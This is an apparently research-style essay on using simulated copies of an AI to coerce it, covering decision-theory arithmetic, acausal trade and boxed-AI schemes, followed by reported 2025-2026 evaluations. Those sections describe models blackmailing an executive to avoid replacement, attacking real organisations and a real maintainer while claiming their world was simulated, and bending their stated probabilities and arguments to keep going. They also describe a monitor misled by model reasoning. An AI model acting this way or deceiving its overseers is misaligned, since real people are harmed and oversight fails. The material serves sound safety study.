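He doubts that an AI could do anything that takes vast resources without leaving its planet. The rule works because testing has the same consequences as refusing. Even with a perfect test, an original that tests keeps its one planet, while a copy that tests loses its ten. An AI that should accept the offer therefore shouldn't test it first. But the simulators have to recognise tests, and some ordinary research could accidentally reveal whether the AI is a copy.

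### Reasoning about an agent without running it

An agent can sometimes work out what another will do without simulating it. If two programs each decide by running the other, neither finishes, because each simulation contains another. If each instead looks for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one, both can find a proof and cooperate. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. A short proof can take much less computing power than a detailed simulation, though nobody has a general way to prove what a large AI will do.

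Proofs about other agents are useful for agents that want to make a deal without meeting, but they don't replace the copies in the attack. A proof contains no instance of the target, so the target can't be inside one, and the simulator has nobody to reward or punish. If most advanced civilisations study other agents through proofs, a target should expect fewer copies of itself.

Soares thinks the simulations in Matolcsi's plan are unnecessary, because an AI that cares about the outside world would respond to the offered reward alone. Matolcsi thinks there is about an even chance that the simulators would have to run simulations anyway, to learn what AIs value and which ones spare people.

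Proofs would also strengthen the policy of refusing threats, because an attacker would not need to run even one test copy if it could prove that the target would refuse.

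## What happens when several parties run copies against one another

Anyone with enough computing power can run copies, so a target may have more than one simulator to consider. Suppose attacker A rewards copies that yield, while a rival, B, runs copies of the same target and rewards those that refuse. Each of A's N_A copies gains g_A by yielding, each of B's N_B copies gains g_B by refusing, and the original loses c by yielding. If the target gives equal credence to being each of them, its expected gain from yielding is

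(N_A × g_A − N_B × g_B − c)/(N_A + N_B + 1).

It therefore yields when

N_A × g_A > N_B × g_B + c.

The earlier attacker runs a million copies, with g_A = 1 and c = 500,000, and the target yields if nobody else is involved. If a defender runs 600,000 copies that each gain 1 by refusing, the right-hand side rises to 1,100,000 and the target refuses, although it still thinks there is a 62.5 per cent chance that it is one of the attacker's copies. The defender needs fewer copies than the attacker because the original's own loss already counts against yielding. If the defender has ten times the attacker's computing power and runs ten million copies, the attacker can win only by raising the stake for each of its copies above 10.5.

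The defender's copies must gain by refusing. Suppose the defender ran 100 million copies and treated them the same whatever they chose. The target's credence in being one of the attacker's copies would fall to about 1 per cent, but the target would still yield, because the extra copies add nothing to either side of the condition. Elga's "brain race" works for Dr. Evil because his extra brains face torture if they surrender.

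Superintelligences might also run copies of each other. *Our Reality*, a speculative post, argues that our universe is probably a simulation run by an AI to learn which rival superintelligences it may meet as it spreads through space. An AI that runs such simulations for research could also use them to make demands. If two superintelligences each demanded a galaxy from the other and both attacks worked, they would swap galaxies, and each would have used computing resources to run the copies.

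### Promises that depend on winning

One of Armstrong's readers proposed using such copies to protect the keeper of a boxed AI. The keeper promises that if humanity ever builds a superintelligence it can trust, that superintelligence will use a large part of a galaxy's resources to simulate the keeper's conversation with the boxed AI. Every copy of the keeper that keeps the box shut will get a surprise party and then a blissful life. The boxed AI can run copies only on the hardware in its box, so the reader expected the rewarded copies to far outnumber the ones it tortures.

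The keeper's side has to win before it can run any of these copies. Suppose the keeper sees a 1 per cent chance that humanity will succeed and keep the promise, and thinks the torture is a thousand times as bad as the blissful life is good. The promise would have to cover about 100 billion rewarded copies to outweigh a million tortured ones. This assumes that the keeper weighs each possible future by the number of copies in it. Under the self-sampling assumption, the keeper can never be more than 1 per cent sure of being a rewarded copy, so no number of rewarded copies would be enough to outweigh the torture.

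The reader acknowledged that the defence doesn't work for negative utilitarians, who think preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness. If no amount of bliss can make up for the torture, adding rewarded copies doesn't help. The defender could still threaten to torture copies that open the box, but then it would be doing what it set out to prevent. The reader advised negative utilitarians to give up their view and suggested some pleasant experiences to help them do so.

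Another reader pointed out that the boxed AI can make promises too. It could commit to torturing the copies if it later escaped another way, and other AIs with the same goals might do so on its behalf. The size of the box would then no longer limit the attack. Both sides would be promising copies they could run only after winning, so the keeper would have to weigh each side's copies by its chance of winning.

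*Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a similar contest over AIs that mainly want to score well in training and evaluations. Redwood Research thinks that whoever ends up in power will probably use some resources to reward AIs for past help, either directly or through anthropic capture, because giving a high score takes almost no resources. An AI that expects this may help whichever side it thinks will win. If developers and their adversaries both promise the highest possible score and are equally easy to help, the AI should side with the adversaries once it thinks they are even slightly more likely to win. Redwood Research therefore suggests making it look likely that the developers will stay in control, and giving such AIs most of what they want as long as they appear to cooperate.

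### An AI that copies itself

A hostile AI could also use copies to defeat the plan to reward AIs for sparing people. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, one reader imagined an AI that kills everyone, takes over the universe and then simulates many societies that are about to build AI. It does this to make its younger self confident that no friendly simulator is watching. The simulations can be short and crude, and the less likely humanity was to win, the fewer the AI needs.

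Suppose humanity has a one in ten thousand chance of winning and would run a million simulations if it won, for an average of 100. The AI then needs to run only about 9,900 simulations of its own for its younger self to be 99 per cent sure that it is not in one of humanity's.

Matolcsi replied that the main cost is paying the copies. The two-simulator condition supports him. If humanity pays ten planets to each copy that spares people, its offer is worth 1,000 planets on average, while the original gives up only one. The AI's 9,900 simulations change the credences but don't change this comparison unless copies that refuse to spare people receive something. The AI would have to offer about 999 planets to save one. It can't avoid this expense by giving the planets to copies that want the same paperclips it does, because it would have made those paperclips anyway, so they give a copy no reason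 to refuse.

Making copies of itself is more useful to an AI that cares about its own survival. When Nelson listed this among the ways his plan could fail, he had in mind an AI that uses something like evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Suppose friendly simulators run 99 copies of the AI and delete any that harm people. The AI could be the original or any of the copies, so if it harms people, it has a 1 per cent chance of survival. Now suppose the AI intends, once it has won, to run 9,900 copies of its early life and let them all live. If it harms people, 9,901 of the 10,000 AIs it could be will survive. Deciding to make the copies is good news for the AI because it means the AI is probably one of them.

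An AI that judges acts only by their effects has no such reason to run the copies. Once it has won, they use up resources and can't help its younger self, which has already made its decision. Even for Nelson's evidential AI, the defence only brings its chance of survival close to what it could have had by sparing people.

### Many simulators with unknown wishes

Matolcsi says his plan could fail if the AI found so many reasons for someone to simulate Earth that humanity's descendants no longer stood out among the possible simulators. The AI might then ignore all simulators and do what it originally wanted, or obey the most likely ones, who might not care about people. He can't rule this out but thinks it's unlikely, because he doubts that many other explanations would be as plausible as a successful humanity simulating Earth. Hostile AIs that had conquered the universe might also simulate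 Earth, but he thinks humanity's descendants would have at least as good a reason to.

The condition for two simulators extends to any number. The target multiplies each simulator's number of copies by its stake. It adds up the results for simulators who want it to yield, subtracts those for simulators who want it to refuse, and yields if the total is greater than c. Simulators who don't reward or punish the choice don't affect the total, however many copies they run. This makes the problem much easier, since many of the suggested motives for running simulations, such as curiosity about history or entertainment, involve no obvious demand on the target.

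Suppose a million copies of a hostile AI exist, and 900,000 of them belong to simulators who only want to watch. The other 100,000 belong to simulators who offer each copy ten planets, some for sparing people and others for killing them. The original AI gives up one planet if it spares people. If it can't tell which demand is more common, the expected rewards cancel, and it kills everyone to keep that planet. If it expects 60,000 copies to be rewarded for sparing people and 40,000 for killing them, the rewards for sparing people are larger by 200,000 planets. Even a lead of two copies would outweigh the one planet it gives up.

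When the original would lose little by meeting a demand, the side with a slight majority of copies can win, provided the target can tell which side that is. If the original would lose 300,000 planets, the demand would fail even with a 60–40 majority. The side with more copies can also lose if the other side's copies have more to gain. For example, 40,000 copies that each stood to gain 20 planets would outweigh 60,000 that each stood to gain ten.

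Soares doubted that most of the competing offers would come from simulators. An AI that had taken over in another branch of history might offer to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the local AI turned its last planet into staples. That AI's branch might also have more weight than the one in which humanity survived. A local AI with planets to spare could accept the offer and still leave Earth alone, because staples can be made anywhere. Humanity would lose out only if better offers used up everything the local AI had.

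Matolcsi also expects success because the first AI to take over may reason badly. Humanity's descendants could be the first simulators it thinks of, and it might grant their request before considering anyone else's. He admits that such an AI might later make ill-advised deals with others. He also concedes that giving humanity everything is probably unwise even for an AI that only wants to survive, because other simulators, or the AI itself, could offer similar terms in exchange for less.

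Simulators could also compete over the target's goal. *‘Value Capture’* considers an AI with a fixed value function, which scores possible outcomes, and a superintelligent core that searches for the output with the highest score. A superintelligence too far away to reach Earth simulates the AI in full and tries to make the core uncertain which value function it should maximise. If several simulators did this with different functions, the designers' function would be only one of several candidates.

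### Escalation and bargaining

If two simulators with equal resources keep adding copies, their efforts cancel and the target does what it would have done with no copies. Both would be better off if neither had started, but a simulator that stops alone gives control to its rival. Committing early to use more resources than the rival doesn't end the contest, because the two simulators then compete to commit first.

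The reader who proposed that a hostile AI could run its own simulations doubted that such an arms race would happen. If Alice would almost certainly beat Bob in a fight over a pie, they can instead agree to give Bob a slice proportional to his small chance of winning. The reader didn't think Bob could get a bigger slice by promising to simulate Alice many times if he won. Humanity's share would likewise depend on its chance of success and what it could offer, and might keep people alive for a billion years or only for one. Greenblatt thought a hundred-millionth of the expected resources should be enough to stop an AI from killing people. On that estimate, even a one in a million chance of controlling everything would be worth 100 times what humanity needs.

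Another commenter warned that tricking young superintelligences would probably provoke retaliation from mature ones. Matolcsi answered that he wants to offer every AI a deal that leaves it better off.

### Alexander's pact

Scott Alexander describes a much more complete settlement in *The Hour I First Believed*, which he presented as speculation for April Fools' Day 2018. It starts from acausal trade, in which two parties who can't communicate make a deal because each can use a model of the other to predict what it will accept and do.

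Alexander imagines an AI that wants paperclips meeting one that wants thumbtacks. If both know that the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, they can avoid the war by rewriting themselves as a single AI that values paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. He calls this a values handshake. It spares both sides the losses of fighting, which could leave them vulnerable to a third party. It also improves on dividing the territory, because the merged AI can use each resource for whichever product it suits best.

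Superintelligences in separate universes could do the same by working out which others probably exist and adopting the average of all their values. Alexander argues that joining this pact is always better than staying out, so every sane superintelligence would join. A powerful member might give weaker ones more than their share, for the same reason that an updateless agent pays in counterfactual mugging. The members would maximise the total utility of everyone willing to join, which a utilitarian would call the moral law.

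The pact can't act directly in a universe that none of its members controls, but it can run copies of the people there. Alexander calls this "simulation capture" and credits the idea to Armstrong. When a person dies, the pact continues a thousand copies of them in a world it controls. People who foresee this have a reason to behave well. He also suggests that identical copies may share a single stream of consciousness, in which case making the copies differ would move most of the person into the simulation. One of his readers objected that a replica on the Moon would then instantly make the person on Earth half as conscious.

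If every simulator joined the pact, no rival would be left to cancel the pact's demands, and a target would know roughly what the simulators wanted. But probably not every superintelligence would join. One that already controls a large universe may lose by adopting the average values, and it would accept the argument for generosity to weaker members only if it still gives weight to the possibility that it could have been weak.

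Heinen (2022), in *Universes Out of Sync*, argues that neither perfect nor imperfect simulations would make the trade possible. A perfect simulation of a universe would be a real universe, and Alexander assumes that real universes can't communicate, so the AI running the simulation couldn't learn anything from it. An imperfect simulation would drift from the original, and nobody could detect the drift without seeing the other universe. A simpler AI would also fall behind when simulating a more complex one. The members would therefore need to agree on a limit to their complexity, but they can't agree on anything until the trade works. Alexander's picture of many universes also requires everything, including consciousness, to be mathematical, which Heinen doubts.

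The argument about perfect simulations seems weak. Alexander rules out signals between separate universes, but an AI that inspects its own simulation is only reading its own computer. Two AIs that simulate each other face an endless regress, which is a real obstacle, though they might avoid it by using proofs.

Drift is a more serious problem, though mainly for one part of Alexander's account. A superintelligence can join the pact without following any universe's history exactly, because it only has to estimate which values are common among the others. But capturing a particular person at death requires that person's memories and the moment they died, so a simulation that had drifted would produce somebody else.

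## Whether today's AI systems act on a belief that they are simulated

Running copies of an AI gains an attacker nothing unless the AI behaves differently when it thinks it may be one of them. The evidence on whether AI systems do this comes from tests and incidents, mostly in 2025 and 2026, in which developers told language models that they were in a simulation or the models suspected a test. No adversary had copied any of these models to make a demand of it. The models mostly questioned whether the websites, companies and people around them were real, rather than wondering, like Dr. Evil, which of several identical instances they were.

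### Better behaviour in a suspected test

In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put AI models in charge of a fictional company's email and left them no harmless way to achieve their goals. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested.

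The researchers sorted these runs by what the model said, rather than assigning the belief at random. A model that was already inclined to refuse may also have been more likely to call the situation a test. But if the belief did cause the difference, the result resembles Bostrom's anthropic capture, with the developers as the supposed simulators.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had the same difficulty with newer ones. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave eight models computer-security exercises in 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to people outside the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs, while three Claude models released later did so in 1 per cent or fewer.

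Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2 per cent of runs that the exercise was a test of its conduct, and the later models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the later models are better behaved or just better at recognising a test. In a 2026 follow-up to its blackmail study, Anthropic tried to avoid this problem by choosing its main cases from runs in which the model never mentioned a test, but acknowledged that a model might suspect one without writing it down.

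### Recklessness in a supposed simulation

Models that think their surroundings are fake have sometimes behaved worse. In a series of security exercises, Anthropic asked models to retrieve a hidden piece of information and told them they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. After reviewing 141,006 runs, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. It later found a fourth incident.

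Anthropic at first accepted the models' explanation that they had thought their targets were part of the simulation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and said it should not have relied on the models' statements alone. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated.

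The worst incident involved Mythos 5, which released malicious software that 15 outside computers installed. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence from the run, on its own, to separate instances of Mythos 5, which judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in about 1 per cent of its actions.

The researchers also paused the run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after it settled on its plan, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88 per cent of its answers. By the time it released the software, it acknowledged it in almost none. Within this run, the model grew more confident that it was in a simulation as evidence against this accumulated, whereas Christiano expected an AI to learn from its mistakes that it was not simulated.

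AISI had a similar incident in July 2026, during exercises in which it deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

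A model can also decide that only part of its world is fake. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes Mythos 5's reasoning that the code-sharing site GitHub was "genuinely real", but the model still treated the developers there as part of the exercise. When Anthropic rebuilt the incidents as a full simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of 150 runs. In about three-quarters of those, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the computers were real but called the people bots or actors.

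In the yield condition, a model that believes its surroundings are simulated gives little weight to c, the harm it would do if they were real. A simulator doesn't have to offer it anything in return. For Mythos 5, the goal of finishing the exercise seems to have been enough. An attacker who wanted a harmful act might therefore only need to persuade such a model that nothing around it was real. This would be less useful to an attacker who wanted obedience, for the same reason that merely telling an AI it is simulated is a weak attack.

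### Whether the belief drives the conduct

The attack assumes that changing the target's beliefs will change its behaviour. Both organisations tested something like this assumption by replaying the incidents. They restarted a model from a saved point in the record, altered what it had seen, and watched what it did next. Another AI model supplied the outside world's responses.

In replays, Anthropic added signs that the internet was real, such as genuine-looking security certificates, just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. The model said its target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays with these signs, up from 11 per cent without them, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of replays in both cases. Telling the model outright that the server was on the public internet stopped it from releasing the software by its original route, but in 22 per cent of replays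 it still looked for a simulated way to release it.

Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary that Mythos 5 had written of its own earlier work, adding as many as 16 statements and clues that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. After about four of these, the model usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm someone real and was out of bounds. With all 16, it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

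AISI's additions may have had a weaker effect partly because they were in a summary of past work, where they were easier to override. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to deal only with the systems named in its task, the model stopped at once in 90 per cent of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent if it had taken three more turns since the reminder.

An unreleased Anthropic research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, and broke into several systems before it recognised a real company and stopped. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays. It always stopped when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real, and never when they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated. This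 is the best evidence that a belief about simulation can control a model's conduct, though the researchers had to write the belief into the model's reasoning to affect its conduct reliably.

Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. More evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model engaged with the company's systems, from 69 per cent of replays to 67. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23 per cent, mostly harmless browsing, and a direct message from the operator cut it to zero. An attacker who made this model doubt that it was in base reality might not change its behaviour.

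What a model is doing may also influence what it says it believes. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of plainly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. One was that he must be an invented character because his project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many real programmers use such assistants. Mythos 5 gave invalid arguments more often than any other model in the comparison, and every one the researchers found, from any model, favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They think Mythos 5 was reasoning towards whatever conclusion would let it finish its task. Such a model might believe in an attacker's copies only when this suited its task.

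Mythos 5 also seems to have adjusted its probability estimates to fit its decisions, whereas the copy attack needs an AI that bases its decisions on its estimates. When Anthropic's researchers once asked how likely it was that the company it was targeting was real, Mythos 5 answered 5 per cent. An AI that weighed the stakes would then continue only if harming a real company was less than 20 times as bad as failing the exercise. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead despite that risk, Mythos 5 lowered its estimate to 1 or 2 per cent. Across all the cases in which it had admitted some risk, it responded to this question by going back to claiming certainty that the target wasn't real 56 per cent of the time, and stopped or cut back its actions only 7 per cent of the time.

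It is also uncertain whether the stated figures were the model's real credences. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27 per cent of answers when the researchers described the question as private, and in 13 per cent otherwise. Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. In 19 per cent of the actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the tool's output indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool's descriptions can be wrong.

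A model's talk of simulation can mislead its overseers too. Anthropic tested an AI monitor on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50 per cent when it could not, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at risk.

### Models that recognise a simulation

Some newer models are good at noticing simulations. In AISI's 100 scenarios, an AI model invented the result of every command, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra usually said that the results were fabricated. The table compares how often each model said this with how often it tried to deliver malicious code.

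| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Said its results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

Among the three OpenAI models, the more suspicious ones also attacked more often. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) already reported the rise in attacks. Greater ability may explain both trends, since when GPT-5.5 stopped, it mostly cited practical obstacles rather than the harm involved. The pattern disappears across all eight models, because Mythos 5 attacked most often but rarely called its results fabricated.

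Anthropic's simulated exercise gives much higher figures for some of the same models. Opus 5 did something severely harmful in 31 per cent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. Anthropic counted more kinds of harm, including faking an identity, and the AI that ran its exercise tried to draw out bad behaviour. Both models did severe harm only after saying, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Neither organisation can tell from such runs what these models would do if they correctly believed they were dealing with real people.

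GPT-6 Astra's readiness to conclude that it is in a simulation could help an attacker, because the model already accepts much of what the attacker wants it to believe. But if it can recognise poor simulations so reliably, it can also treat a lack of flaws as evidence that it is the original, unless the attacker's copies are much more convincing than AISI's scenarios.

### What a test of the attack would need

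In none of these studies was a model told that copies of it existed and would gain or lose by its choice. The closest work uses questionnaires. In a 2024 dataset, Oesterheld and colleagues asked language models about Newcomb-like problems, including cases with predictors and agents that reason alike. More capable models tended to give answers closer to evidential decision theory, which judges an act by the outcomes it is evidence for. But when AISI restarted Mythos 5 from the same edited summary in separate replays, the model often called the attack harmful if asked about it and continued attacking if left to its task. A model's answers about copies may therefore be weak evidence of what it would do in the middle of a long task.

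An experiment on the attack would need to observe the model at work. Copying is easy, because every replay is a copy. The experimenters would need one instance whose choice had a real but harmless downside, and others whose treatment depended on their choices. They would also need a reward that the model is known to work for in ordinary tasks, since otherwise g could be zero.

Experimenters should vary the number of copies, the reward and the loss separately. Suppose that if the target yields, the original loses 10 and each copy gains 1. With 5 copies, a target that follows the yield condition is 83 per cent sure that it is a copy, but it refuses. With 20 copies, it is 95 per cent sure, and it yields. A model that yields both times may just be reacting to the idea of being simulated, while one that refuses both times may be following a policy against threats or acting as though it is real.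 The experimenters could begin to separate these explanations by telling some models that the copies would run regardless of the model's choice, and others that the copies would run only if the experimenters predicted that the model would yield.

The hardest part would be dealing with the model's suspicion that it is in an experiment, which would be correct for both the original and the copies. The model might then give in to a demand because it thought its developers wanted it to. The experimenters could check this by using some demands that developers would welcome and others that they would dislike. If the model met only the welcome ones, regardless of the number of copies, it would be deferring to its developers rather than to whoever ran the copies.
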